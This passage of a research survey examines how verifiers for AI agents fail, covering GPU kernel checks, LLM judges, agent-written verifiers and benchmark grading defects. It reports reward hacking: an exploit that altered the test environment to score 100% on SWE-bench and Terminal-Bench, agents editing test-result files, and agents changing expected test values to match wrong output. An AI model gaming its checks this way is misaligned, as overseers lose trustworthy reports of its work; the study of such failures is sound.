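| Two chosen inputs per problem | 98.0% of 7,384 | The selection excludes inputs that reject the correct kernel |
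| Five chosen inputs per problem | 100% of 7,384 | The selection excludes inputs that reject the correct kernel |

KernelBench-Verified multiplies each input by 1, 3, 0.01 and −1, and lowers the tolerance to 0.001. The scaled inputs account for 4.0 of the 8.5 points and the tolerance for 4.5. Multiplying by −1 exposes a missing ReLU, but none of the four versions changes the shape of the data, so faults in partial blocks remain hidden. Even so, Du and colleagues report that under the hardened check the headline speed of generated kernels fell from 1.43 to 0.88 times that of PyTorch, which changed the overall result from faster than PyTorch to slower.

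Harsher inputs can make a check reject correct kernels, as the fuzzer did 107 times. Suppose a kernel adds 4,096 positive and negative numbers that largely cancel. The total and the tolerance stay small, while the rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. When Du and colleagues multiplied such inputs by 300, a correct kernel exceeded the tolerance. Inputs that all have the same sign can be much larger, because the total and the tolerance grow with them. The team had reconstructed this fuzzer from Sarkar's description. Sarkar's own fuzzer rejected none of its 15 correct kernels, so the 107 rejections are evidence about extreme values and don't show a defect in the original.

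Two well-chosen inputs caught more faults than five random ones, and in most cases one of the two was an ordinary random input. The 98.0% is optimistic because the researchers chose the inputs using the same faults they then counted. When they chose inputs using half of the faults and scored them on the other half, the figure was 94.8%. But both halves came from the same rules, so the chosen inputs may do worse on new kinds of fault, as the repaired checks of Bhardwaj and colleagues did.

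A language model can write many of these inputs. Du and colleagues asked one to expose 1,154 faults that KernelBench's inputs had missed. Given a plain warning that tests may miss subtle bugs, the model exposed 42.9% of them. Given a description of the fault families and of safe input sizes, it exposed 61.0%, although it also had more attempts. It exposed fewer, 57.3%, when shown examples of the faulty code, because it wrote inputs for those examples and missed similar faults elsewhere.

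Results vary even more for whole networks. In 48 networks, KernelBench's inputs missed 17.3% of the faults that the researchers had proved detectable, about the same as for single operations, although the researchers had searched less thoroughly for inputs that would expose faults in networks. Of all distinct altered programs, 43.0% passed, compared with 25.7% for single operations. The share that passed was 90% for VGG-19, a long chain of similar layers, and 11% for ResNet-18, which has branches and repeatedly rescales its values. In a long chain of similar layers, later layers can shrink an early error until it fits within the tolerance.

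The reference was unreliable for two further networks. In one, the official 32-bit reference differed from a 64-bit run of the same code by up to 0.74, well outside the benchmark's tolerance. A verdict on a kernel for that problem doesn't show whether the kernel is correct, because a correct kernel may fail and the reference would fail its own test.

These faults are artificial, and each changes a single place in the code. As a small check against more natural mistakes, Du and colleagues asked a language model to write 60 optimised kernels. Three were wrong. One did not compile, one crashed because of a missing boundary check, and one returned wrong values. The last two resemble faults in the collection, but two examples are too few to show that the collection's mix of faults is realistic. The whole measurement took about 30 hours on one GPU, so a team could repeat it with faults from its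 own agent.

### Kernels that had already passed

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, examined kernels written by language models. They used a public collection of 8,920 training examples, each ending in a kernel that replaces a piece of PyTorch code. They kept seven types of operation, which left 3,134 kernels, 2,970 of them with a recorded speedup. From those 2,970, they removed 51 that take no fractional numbers as input and 281 that failed because of the compiler or test software, leaving 2,638.

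Shah and Shrestha say these 2,638 kernels had passed the collection's own tests. The collection doesn't record whether a kernel was correct, so they inferred this from the recorded speedups. It listed a speedup for one kernel whose output their software couldn't read. The comparison below doesn't depend on this inference, because they ran their own copy of KernelBench's check on every kernel. The copy gave the same result as KernelBench's code in 98.5% of the 1,030 cases where they ran both.

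Their stricter verifier has twelve tests, ten of which apply to this collection. They cover unusual values, new shapes, several number formats, repeated runs and other properties. A kernel fails if it fails any of them. The two checks gave these verdicts:

| | Passes the stricter check | Fails the stricter check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench accepts | 985 | 1,487 | 2,472 |
| KernelBench rejects | 14 | 152 | 166 |
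| Total | 999 | 1,639 | 2,638 |

Of the 1,487 kernels that only KernelBench accepted, 958 failed a test that uses no tolerance, such as one that runs the kernel five times on the same input and requires identical results. No choice of tolerance in KernelBench's formula would resolve those cases. KernelBench has since lowered its tolerance for 32-bit numbers a hundredfold, to 0.0001. With that setting, 1,263 kernels still passed its check and failed the stricter one, only 15% fewer than before.

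If the stricter check were the ground truth, KernelBench's check would have passed 1,487 of 1,639 wrong kernels, an α of 91%. This is far above the 16.9% in the mutation study, partly because the kernels had probably passed a similar test before they entered the collection, which would have removed most of the errors that KernelBench can catch. The 91% therefore does not estimate α for an agent's untested proposals.

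The larger question is whether those 1,639 kernels are really wrong. The most common failure, found in 868 kernels, was in handling infinities and NaN ("not a number", the value computers use for an undefined result such as 0/0). The test puts these values in the input and requires them to appear in the output wherever the PyTorch version would produce them. The failing kernels typically returned an ordinary number instead.

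Shah and Shrestha argue that a replacement for a PyTorch module should behave like that module. This also matters in practice, because a NaN during training usually means something has gone wrong, and a kernel that turns it into an ordinary number hides the problem. They found two bugs in their own kernels during development because the kernels produced NaN values. They acknowledge that a kernel's author may never have meant it to handle NaN input. A user who runs a finished model on clean data may never see the difference.

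The results depend heavily on the test for NaN and infinity. In the whole collection, 1,043 kernels (39.5%) failed a check that uses no tolerance, but the number drops to 229 (8.7%) without that test. Some of the remaining failures would matter to almost anyone. One matrix kernel returned the same block of memory on every call, so each new result overwrote the previous one. Its listed speedup of 4.04 times came from the same fault. Other requirements matter only to some users. The verifier rejected 420 kernels for failing at a new shape, which may not matter to a company that always uses one shape. Some users also accept tiny differences between runs in exchange for speed.

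Shah and Shrestha examined 31 of the disputed kernels by hand. They judged 16 to be broken, eight to have real errors whose importance depends on the tolerance, and seven to be outside the scope of the test. The sample covered every type of failure, but not in proportion to how often each occurred, so these shares don't apply to all 1,487 disputed kernels. In a second collection of 213 kernels written in NVIDIA's CUDA language, only one returned wrong values on varied inputs at the original shape and number format, but 37 failed at new shapes.

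The stricter check is therefore a reasonable test of whether a kernel can replace PyTorch code anywhere, but it demands more than many users need. Its 62.1% failure rate is not the share of kernels that would give a typical user wrong answers. Estimating that share would require running the kernels inside the models they were meant for, which the study did not do.

### When no tolerance works

Tightening the tolerance catches more faults but eventually rejects correct kernels. With 16-bit numbers, the same tolerance can both miss faults and reject correct kernels. Yoo, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MKEvolve* on an attention block, the part of a language model that combines information from different words. They used BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. They planted five bugs, one at a time, and ran each faulty version and the correct one 20 times.

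With a tolerance of 0.001, the check rejected all 20 correct outputs. With 0.01, it rejected none of them but missed two of the five bugs in every run. In one of the missed bugs, the kernel kept a running total in 16 bits instead of 32. This error was no larger than the rounding error of a correct 16-bit kernel, so any tolerance on the final output strict enough to catch the bug would also reject correct kernels.

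The other missed bug was a softmax that omits the standard safeguard against overflow. Softmax raises e to the power of each input, and for inputs above about 89 the result is too large for the number format. Correct code prevents this by first subtracting the largest input from all of them. On moderate inputs, code without this step gives nearly the same answer, so comparing outputs can hardly detect the bug at any tolerance. An input of 100 would expose it. This bug was therefore hard to catch mainly because of the test inputs, while the running-total bug was hard to catch mainly because of the number format.

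Yoo and colleagues propose checking each step of the computation separately, with a tolerance based on the errors of correct runs at that step. This caught the unsafe softmax in 12 of 20 runs, because it checked for the error before later steps could shrink it. It still missed the 16-bit running total every time. In the feed-forward block, a tolerance of 0.01 again rejected every correct output. At 0.1, checking the final output caught 65 of 120 faulty runs, while checking each step caught 100.

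The dilemma almost disappeared with 32-bit numbers. On the attention block, the final check caught 80 of 100 faulty runs and the step-by-step check caught 81, and neither rejected a correct output. The step-by-step check also needs a trusted result to compare with each intermediate step. When an agent merges several steps into one fast kernel, the intermediate results are no longer available to compare, so this check works best before the merging.

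### AutoKernel's five stages

Jaber and Jaber combined several of these ideas into one check in their system, AutoKernel. An agent edits a kernel, and a program that the agent can't change tests and times the result. AutoKernel keeps the edit if the kernel passes five stages of tests and runs more than 1% faster than the best version so far.

| Stage | What it runs | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
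| Smoke test | One small input, in under a second | Code that does not compile, output of the wrong shape, very large numerical errors |
| Shape sweep | 8 to 10 sizes in three number formats | Errors that depend on size or format, such as a partial block that the kernel handles wrongly |
| Numerical stability | Difficult values, such as rows of large identical numbers | Overflow in a softmax without its safeguard, division by a value near zero |
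| Determinism | The same input three times, with identical results required | Threads that do not wait for one another |
| Edge cases | Sizes such as 1,023 and 4,097 | Skipped or extra elements at the end of the data |

The check runs in stages, starting with the quickest test, and a failure at any stage rejects the kernel. The tolerance ranges from 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers to 0.02 for BF16. The full check, the timing of the kernel and the agent's own work each take about 30 seconds, so the agent can make 300 to 400 attempts in a ten-hour night.

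The list of faults describes what Jaber and Jaber intend each stage to catch, but they did not plant faults to see how many the stages catch. They report that all 34 configurations of their starter kernels passed, which gives no information about α. The other studies suggest some gaps. No stage puts NaN values into the input, so a kernel that replaces them with ordinary numbers could pass. The error from a 16-bit running total could also stay within the BF16 tolerance, as it did in the attention test.

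The determinism stage can also miss an intermittent fault. If threads get out of step in one run out of ten, all three runs will be clean about 73% of the time. A kernel that reuses one block of memory for its results would pass automatically unless the test copies each result before the next run. The stage can reject correct kernels, too, if their threads add numbers in a varying order.

AutoKernel uses a weaker version of the check on KernelBench problems. It runs five trials with a tolerance of 0.01, looks for NaN and infinity in the output, and repeats the run three times, but it doesn't vary the shape.

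Choosing the fastest kernel makes these gaps more serious. Many of the faults in this section save time. A kernel that skips the last block does less work, and one that doesn't make its threads wait finishes sooner. Faulty kernels may therefore be more common among the fastest passing kernels than among all passing kernels. An α measured on randomly planted faults doesn't include this effect, which can grow as an agent keeps optimising against the same test.

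## The same work graded by several verifiers

Planted faults let researchers control what is wrong with a program, but the faults may not resemble the mistakes that agents make. Another design uses work that agents have already finished. Researchers grade the same work with several verifiers and compare each one's verdicts with those of a verifier they trust. Shah and Shrestha did this with two checks on GPU kernels. Other teams have done it with customer-service conversations, software patches and desktop tasks.

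The verifiers have to grade the same runs so that only their verdicts differ. A verifier normally influences what an agent produces, so if each were used in a separate improvement loop, the results could differ because of the verdicts or because of luck in what the agents proposed.

### Verifier strength

Wang and Qi used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. They ran the agent four times on each of 20 airline tasks, for a total of 80 runs. Their trusted verifier compares the final database with the one the benchmark's own solution produces. For four of the runs, it also checks the agent's messages for required information. It passed 38 runs and failed 42.

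They define a verifier's strength as the Matthews correlation between its verdicts and the trusted ones. Let A be the number of correct runs that the verifier passes, B the wrong runs it rejects, C the wrong runs it passes, and D the correct runs it rejects. Then:

strength = (AB − CD) / √[(A + C)(A + D)(B + C)(B + D)]

The result is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. An LLM judge that checked written statements about each run passed 4 wrong runs and rejected 8 correct ones. With A = 30, B = 38, C = 4 and D = 8, the result is 1,108/1,580, or 0.70.

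The judge was right on 85% of the runs, but plain accuracy can make a useless verifier look good. If 90% of runs are correct, a verifier that passes everything is right 90% of the time. The Matthews correlation avoids this because AB − CD equals the number of correct runs times the number of wrong runs times (1 − α − φ). A verifier that passes everything has α = 1 and φ = 0, so this product is zero. (The denominator is zero as well, and by convention the strength is then 0.)

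| Verifier | Runs graded | Strength | α | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database and required messages (the trusted verifier) | 80 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Database comparison alone | 80 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LLM judge | 80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Match with the reference solution's actions | 72 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Passes everything | 80 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The database comparison reaches 1.00 because it is almost the same as the trusted verifier. The message check applied to only four runs and passed all of them.

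The LLM judge and the action match have nearly the same strength, but the judge more often rejects correct runs, while the action match more often passes wrong ones. In a gate, only false accepts let a harmful change through, so Wang and Qi recommend a separate limit on α where such changes would do serious damage. With 20 tasks, though, the difference between the two verifiers is not statistically significant.

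The judge's errors were concentrated in a few tasks, so the 80 runs provide less evidence than 80 independent runs would. All four false accepts came from one task, and the eight false rejects came from two. When Wang and Qi resampled whole tasks instead of single runs, the 95% interval for the judge's strength ran from 0.36 to 1.00. They calculate that showing an α of at most 0.05 would take about 59 separate failed tasks with no false accepts.

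### Does a weaker verifier choose worse changes?

To see what low strength costs, Wang and Qi weakened the trusted verifier in a controlled way. They flipped each of its verdicts with probability ε, used the flipped verdicts to choose the best of eight system prompts on the training tasks, and then measured the chosen prompt on the test tasks with the original verifier. The loss, compared with the prompt that the unflipped verifier would have chosen, was as follows:

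| Share of verdicts flipped | Strength | Loss in test pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.003 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.016 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.033 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.067 |

The losses grow as expected, but the evidence is weak. The fitted slope is −0.065 with a 95% interval from −0.234 to 0.120, which includes zero. The eight prompts were also too similar for the choice to matter much, because the prompt that a perfect verifier would choose was only 0.069 better than the average one. A second set of tasks, about retail orders, showed no trend. Wang and Qi estimate that a clear answer would need about 220 test tasks.

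Random flips are also a mild error. If 20% of verdicts flip, a prompt that succeeds 60% of the time appears to succeed 56% of the time, and one that succeeds 40% appears to succeed 44%. The better prompt still looks better, and extra runs make the difference clearer. The real judge repeated its mistakes on the same tasks, so extra runs of those tasks would not correct them. A real verifier with a strength of 0.6 could therefore choose worse changes than this experiment suggests.

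### A gate that ignored half of its instructions

Wang and Qi found a worse failure in the platform they had built to improve their company's agents. Before the platform fine-tunes a model, an LLM judge scores the diversity of the training examples from 0 to 1. The judge is prompted to give higher scores to sets drawn from many tasks and lower scores to sets dominated by a few. The engineers had assumed the gate worked because it always returned a score.

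With examples from three tasks, the judge returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, whether the largest task supplied a third of the examples or 83%. Deleting every mention of imbalance from the prompt didn't change the score. Across the whole test, the score was the same at all four levels of imbalance in 9 of 37 configurations. All nine used the smallest of three judge models, but so did 33 of the 37 configurations overall, so the count alone doesn't show that the model was the cause. On identical inputs, however, the scores from both larger models changed with the imbalance.

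Wang and Qi compare this constant score to a verifier of zero strength. The comparison is accurate for imbalance but too harsh for the gate as a whole, which scored sets higher when they were drawn from more tasks. With six tasks, the same model and prompt did respond to imbalance. The failure therefore depends on the input as well as the model, so one successful trial would not have ruled it out.

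It took only 40 calls to test a gate by deleting the property it should measure and checking whether the score changed. A more specific instruction also helped. When the prompt told the judge to give at most 0.10 if one task supplied more than half of the examples, the judge did so in all 30 runs. With the original wording, it never scored the same inputs that low.

### What a rollback restores

If a weak verifier approves a bad change, the platform may have to undo it. Wang and Qi tested undoing prompt edits, using the trusted verifier throughout. Two sets of runs of an unchanged agent agreed on only 95% of test tasks, because both the agent and the simulated customer vary. After an edit and a rollback from a saved copy, agreement was again 95%.

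They then had a model write three replacement prompts without seeing the old one. On the training tasks, two sets of runs of the unchanged agent agreed 98% of the time. With the replacement prompts, the agent agreed with the original on only 75%, 83% and 90% of the tasks, and the gate rejected all three.

A rollback also can't change what customers have already experienced. Three accepted edits, while in use, changed the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation. About as many tasks went from failure to success as from success to failure, so the average pass rate barely changed. Wang and Qi conclude that a change should go live without human approval only if the platform keeps the old version and has measured the verifier's strength. They tested this only for prompt edits, and their data don't establish how strong the verifier must be.

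### Verifiers that agents write

A self-improving agent may train on tasks for which nobody has written a verifier. It can write one itself, but this is harder in one respect than solving the task, because a verifier has to accept every correct answer and a solver only has to find one.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VerifierBench* on 222 tasks that involve calling tools, changing an application's state or repairing code. Each of 19 models received the instructions and environment that a solver would get, and wrote a program that returns pass or fail. The researchers then ran these programs on 4,993 hidden cases, 1,566 of them correct and 3,427 wrong. The correct cases include alternative solutions, and the wrong ones include 798 deliberate attempts to deceive a verifier.

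Every model's verifiers were better at rejecting wrong work than at accepting correct work. Depending on the model, they rejected 79% to 96% of wrong cases but accepted only 21% to 70% of correct ones. GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall, rejected 95% of wrong cases and accepted 67% of correct ones. Tool calls were the easiest to verify. Verifiers accepted an average of 79% of correct cases there, compared with 40% for code and 28% for application state.

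Most of the false rejects came from verifiers that rejected every case for their task. In records for nine of the models, such verifiers produced 88% to 96% of the false rejects. In a separate set of GPT-6 Astra's verifiers, about a third rejected everything. These verifiers also inflate the rejection rates for wrong cases, because a program that always returns "fail" rejects every wrong case. Yin and colleagues therefore add the percentage of correct cases accepted to the percentage of wrong cases rejected and subtract 100, so a verifier that always gives the same verdict scores zero. When no verdicts are missing, this score equals 100 × (1 − α − φ). The 19 models scored between 10.6 and 62.1.

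A single trial with a correct solution exposes a verifier that rejects everything. The agents had no correct solution, and the test cases they could write themselves often failed to reveal the mistake.

Suppose the spring task lets the agent report the energy in any unit, but the verifier accepts only joules. The agent tests its verifier on "0.25 J", which passes, and on "0.5 J", which fails. Both results are what the agent expected, yet the verifier rejects the correct answer "250 mJ". Yin and colleagues call this confirmatory self-testing. Testing more wrong answers, or more correct answers in joules, would not reveal the error. The agent has to test answers that the task allows but the verifier might reject, such as correct answers in other units.

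The researchers found this pattern in eight of the 16 faulty verifiers they examined closely. In one, for a repair to the web framework Django, the agent's own test solution changed one file, and the agent never tested the verifier on a valid repair in a different file. In the other eight, the agent submitted the verifier although no correct solution had fully passed it. One of these, for a banking task, rejected all nine correct solutions because they used a harmless query about past disputes that was missing from its list of permitted tools. The researchers chose the 16 cases to explain known failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each pattern is.

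Some designs avoid the banking mistake by ignoring actions that only read data. *ARE* (2025), a platform from Meta Superintelligence Labs for testing agents, compares an agent's run with a reference solution using only the actions that change something, so an extra query can't make a correct run fail. It requires an exact match for some details of those actions and uses an LLM judge for others.

### How much the surrounding software matters

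The quality of a generated verifier also depends on the harness in which the model works. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, gave the same model, GLM-5.2, to eight harnesses and compared the resulting verifiers with the official ones from existing benchmarks. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

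If two verifiers each pass half of the work, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so 90% observed agreement gives κ = 0.8. A missing verdict counted as a wrong one. On τ²-bench, the seven existing harnesses ranged from 0.16 to 0.73 with the same model.

Their own harness, Veritas, reached a κ of 0.79. It gives the agent a description of the evidence the verifier will receive, a library of rules from fields such as banking and air travel, and nine principles for writing verifiers. One principle is to make each check as loose as possible while still distinguishing correct work from incorrect work. Without these principles, κ fell to 0.25, below the 0.56 of the harness Veritas is built on. The agent still had the extra rules and evidence, but used them to add checks that rejected correct work.

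Veritas's lead over the best existing harness is uncertain. It was 0.06 on τ²-bench, while two runs of the existing harness differed by 0.08. The researchers also designed Veritas using the same τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks they tested it on. Veritas also led by 0.08 and 0.07 on two benchmarks of terminal work, and these results are better evidence because the researchers added those benchmarks after settling the design.

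Even so, its verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. They rejected 97% of the runs in which the agent did nothing, and 89% of the incomplete or corrupted solutions that the official tests also reject. As in VerifierBench, the verifiers mostly erred by rejecting correct work.

In one example, an agent wrote a verifier that was too strict. An airline customer had asked to use her free baggage allowance on a basic-economy ticket. The agent saw that no basic-economy passenger in the existing bookings had a bag, and it required zero bags. The airline's policy entitled the customer to one, so the verifier rejected a correct booking. With the rule library, the same agent found a related rule and required one bag.

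### Errors in the trusted verifier

All these comparisons assume that the trusted verifier is right. Zhang and colleagues also tested the official verifiers, using solutions whose correctness they could establish separately. They found these defects by running the verifiers:

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam, with one checking program per task | 82 | 27 tasks accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one |
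| τ²-bench, airline and banking | 146 | 33 tasks accept a solution with a missing step or a wrong value; in 24 others, doing nothing passes the database comparison |
| DeepSWE, long programming tasks | 106 | 36 tasks give full marks after the researchers remove part of the correct patch |
| MCP-Atlas, tool use graded by an LLM judge | 500 | 72 verdicts change on identical input; the judge rejects 47 correct paraphrases |
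| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 tasks accept a defective solution |

Most defects in the checking programs caused them to accept wrong work. In Agents' Last Exam, one program gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". Another accepted a medical survival analysis in which random numbers replaced the survival times.

Official verifiers may be too lenient and generated ones too strict because they are tested differently. The developers of a benchmark usually have a reference solution and would notice if their verifier rejected it, but they are less likely to try many wrong solutions. An agent that writes a verifier without a correct solution can't run the same test, so it may not notice that its verifier is too strict.

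The τ²-bench defect could affect Wang and Qi's results. The 24 tasks in which doing nothing passes the database comparison all come from the 50-task airline set. In 23 of them, the official verifier has no other check, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks. Wang and Qi's trusted verifier is the same database comparison for 76 of the 80 runs. If their 20 test tasks include some of these 23, a few of the LLM judge's "false rejects" may be correct rejections of failed runs, and the judge's true strength could be higher or lower than 0.70.

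Expert review reduces such errors but doesn't remove them. Zhang and colleagues describe how OpenAI screened tasks for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. In 2024, 93 developers reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks. They flagged 61% for tests that could reject valid solutions, and the screening discarded 68% in all. The final 500 tasks came from the remainder, but a year later other researchers found 26 whose tests accepted wrong patches. SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, also needed repairs after outside audits.

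A fault in shared software can affect many tasks at once. Yin and colleagues had planned to include 37 Terminal-Bench tasks but removed all of them after checking the official verifiers. In 35 of the tasks, the program that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

### When grading changes the evidence

A verifier can also return the right verdict and still cause a wrong one later. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found this fault in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. To find the expected result, its scoring function resets the database and runs the reference solution, but it does not then restore the agent's version. This does not affect the benchmark's own software, which uses the verdict immediately and never reads the database again.

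Chen's software graded each run a second time after the conversation had ended. By then the database held the reference solution, so the grading function compared the reference with itself, and an agent that only said goodbye could pass the database check.

To correct the results, Chen repeated the recorded actions of 4,320 runs on a clean database. The success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Of the 1,491 runs that had really failed, 1,244 had passed under the old grades, so α was 83%. No correct run had been graded a failure, so φ was zero. By Wang and Qi's measure, the old grades had a strength of about 0.34.

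The error also changed which agent looked best. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had led with 98.0%, just ahead of Qwen3.7-Plus with 97.7%. After the correction it was third, about nine points behind Qwen3.7-Plus. A self-improving agent that used the uncorrected grades to compare two versions of itself could have kept the worse one.

Chen then built eight tests for scoring functions. Five check that grading doesn't change the evidence, for example that a second call gives the same verdict and that grading order doesn't matter. The other three use known answers. A run that achieves nothing must fail, while the reference solution and an accepted alternative spelling of a required answer must both pass. To see what these tests can detect, Chen planted seven classes of defect in three scoring set-ups, using several versions of each. Of the 57 combinations that demonstrably changed the function's behaviour,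 the tests caught 54, including some from every class.

All three misses were the same defect, a function that hides its own internal errors, missed once in each set-up. One of the tests checks what happens after an error, but the function hid the error, so the test was recorded as not applicable. Chen wrote all the defects, so 54 out of 57 is not an estimate of how many unknown faults the tests would find. But the tests take little effort to run, and the requirement that an idle agent must fail would also expose the airline tasks that give full marks for doing nothing.

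### Repairing one verifier with another

When two verifiers disagree, at least one is wrong, so disagreements are a good place to look for errors. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) used disagreements to improve programs that check an agent's work in 33 desktop applications. They ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and graded each result with both a checking program and an LLM judge. The two disagreed on 159 tasks. The checking program was at fault in 76 of these, and an automatic procedure repaired 68 of them within three attempts.

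The researchers then compared both verifiers with human verdicts on 120 other runs. The repaired programs agreed with people on 113 runs, and the LLM judge agreed with them on 95. Before the repairs, the programs had agreed with people about 85% of the time. The judge worked mainly from screenshots, where some mistakes are hard to see. For example, two words wrongly put in one spreadsheet cell can look as if they are in two neighbouring cells, whereas a program can read the cells directly.

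This comparison favours the programs somewhat, because Wei and colleagues left out tasks that programs couldn't check reliably, such as those that depend on whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right boxes. The repair method also examined only the 159 disagreements, so it would have missed any wrong result that both verifiers accepted among the other 291 tasks. Still, the judge helped to improve the programs even though it was less accurate, because it made different mistakes.

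Existing software can provide another kind of reference. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran 500 scientific and technical programs on many inputs. An agent sees some of the inputs and outputs, but not the code, and must write a program that behaves the same way. The verifier compares the two programs on hidden inputs, allowing harmless differences in format.

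In one task, repairing robot descriptions, an agent's program passed all six visible cases but failed a hidden one because it tried to convert an unfamiliar category name to a whole number. Before releasing a task, Li and colleagues confirm that the original program passes and that three programs that only repeat visible outputs fail. Trusted answers are easy to produce in large numbers this way, but they include any mistakes in the original software.

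### When the agent can adapt to the verifier

A verifier's strength, like α, depends on the work it grades, and a self-improving agent changes that work because it keeps whatever passes. Suppose a verifier passes 1,000 correct runs and 10 of 1,000 wrong ones, and those 10 all edit the file that holds the test results. Its α is 0.01 and its strength is 0.99. If the agent learns that editing the file works, most of its wrong runs may do so, and α will approach 1 even though the verifier hasn't changed.

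The official tests for SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench ran in an environment that the agent or its patch could alter. Zhang and colleagues describe an exploit that used this weakness to score 100% on all three benchmarks without solving a single task. Comparing verifiers on ordinary patches would miss the weakness if none of the patches exploited it.

Researchers can add known attacks to the fixed collection, as Yin and colleagues did. GPT-6 Astra's verifiers accepted 7.4% of those attacks. That figure covers only attacks that people had already thought of. An agent under selection may find others, and it will repeat any that succeed.

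False rejects can also have larger effects in a training loop than on fixed work, where they only add to the verifier's error count. If the verifier rejects a valid method during training, the agent gets no reward for that method and may stop using it, so later samples contain fewer examples that could reveal the mistake.

None of these studies measured how a verifier's error rates change as an agent adapts to it. Zhang and colleagues did not test their generated verifiers inside an improvement loop and leave that to future work. Wang and Qi's experiment with flipped verdicts included selection, but only a single choice among eight prompts, none of which an agent had written in response to the weakened verifier.

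## What agents miss when they check their own work

Agents that write verifiers often test them only on answers they already expect to pass or fail. The same habit does more direct harm when an agent checks its own solution, because the result determines whether the agent submits the work or keeps repairing it. In scientific programming, for example, a program can run without an error, print plausible numbers and still compute the wrong thing. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, examined how agents check programs that use the finite element method.

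### The finite element method and the study

Engineers use the finite element method to calculate how an object bends, stretches or vibrates under load. The method divides the object into small pieces, called elements, which meet at points called nodes. Inside each element, simple formulas called shape functions approximate how the displacement varies from node to node.

As a simple example, suppose two springs are joined end to end, each with a stiffness of 200 N/m. A wall holds the left end, and a force of 10 N pulls the right end. The forces must balance at the joint and at the free end, which gives two equations. Solving them shows that the joint moves 0.05 m and the free end 0.1 m. A finite element program sets up similar equations for every node and combines them as Ku = f, where K is the stiffness matrix, u the displacements and f the loads. For a vibrating object, it also includes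 the mass and advances the solution in small time steps.

Hamdi and colleagues wrote 17 tasks of this kind, on topics including vibrating solids, bending plates and metals that stay stretched after the load is removed. Fifteen language models attempted each task five times in a single reply, without running code. The best, Claude Fable 5.1, was right in 87.1% of its attempts.

Six of the models also worked as agents that could run, test and revise code. Each made five attempts per task in each of two harnesses. SimpleAgent, which the researchers built, accepts a submission if the agent has run some code and the latest run ended without an error. OpenHands is a general coding harness with files, a command line and web access. A ground-truth oracle then passed each submission only if it matched a reference program on every input in a fixed set.

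The agents made 1,020 attempts. In 94 of these they submitted nothing, usually because they ran out of tokens. Of the 926 submissions, 677 were correct and 249 (27%) were wrong. The agents had tested their work in all 249 cases. The researchers sorted the weaknesses in those tests into six categories, and one submission could have several:

| Weakness | Wrong submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
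| Inadequate test coverage | 182 (73.1%) | The tests use only a cube |
| Reliance on general consistency checks | 175 (70.3%) | The agent treats a symmetric stiffness matrix as evidence that the formulas are right |
| An error shared by the tests and the code | 71 (28.5%) | Both misread a material parameter |
| A test changed to fit the output | 30 (12.0%) | The agent replaces a correct expected stress with one that matches its wrong result |
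| A change after the last test | 15 (6.0%) | An untested edit produces an impossible negative value |
| A test that is too loose | 11 (4.4%) | The tolerance exceeds the expected displacement, so an answer of zero passes |

Fourteen of the 15 untested changes happened in SimpleAgent. Its gate is a functional check on the latest run and doesn't confirm that the agent submits the code it ran.

### Untested cases

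One task was to write a program that computes how a solid body vibrates, using brick-shaped elements with eight corners. GPT-5.6 Sol tested its program only on a unit cube aligned with the coordinate axes. The tests passed, but the program failed when the oracle ran it on a mesh of distorted bricks.

A cube can hide mistakes in the geometry. The program first works out how quickly the displacement changes along the element's own coordinates, then converts these slopes to ordinary coordinates using a matrix that depends on the element's shape. For example, a cube could hide the mistake of swapping that matrix's rows and columns, though GPT-5.6 Sol may have made a different mistake.

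Pushing the top edge of a flat square element sideways makes a parallelogram with x = a + 0.5b and y = b, where a and b are the element's own coordinates. If the displacement at each point equals x, its slope should be 1 along x and 0 along y. In the element's coordinates, the slopes are 1 along a and 0.5 along b. The correct conversion keeps the first slope at 1 and changes the second to 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. The swapped matrix gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and 0.5, both wrong. On the original square, the conversion changes nothing, so both programs correctly give 1 and 0.

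The agent can test any number of squares whose a and b run along x and y without finding this mistake, but one parallelogram or tilted square would reveal it. The agent needs to notice that the task allows elements its tests leave out, even if it doesn't know which mistake it has made.

### Checks too general to fix a value

GLM-5.2 worked on the same vibration task. It confirmed that its stiffness matrix was symmetric, that the model responded properly when the whole body moved without deforming, and that the program computed the right volume factor for a unit cube. The agent concluded from these results that its formulas were correct, but its program also failed on distorted bricks.

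A correct program has all of these properties, but so do many wrong ones. If a program doubles every entry in the stiffness matrix, the matrix is still symmetric and moving the whole body still produces no internal force, but every displacement under a steady load is half what it should be. The consistency check on the spring script could miss errors in the same way.

In another example, from *Rules to Tools*, Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2026) deliberately made a function rotate a field in space the wrong way. The function still passed three general checks: rotating by zero changed nothing, rotating back restored the original, and the size of the field stayed the same. The mistake appeared only when they compared values of the rotated field with values computed another way.

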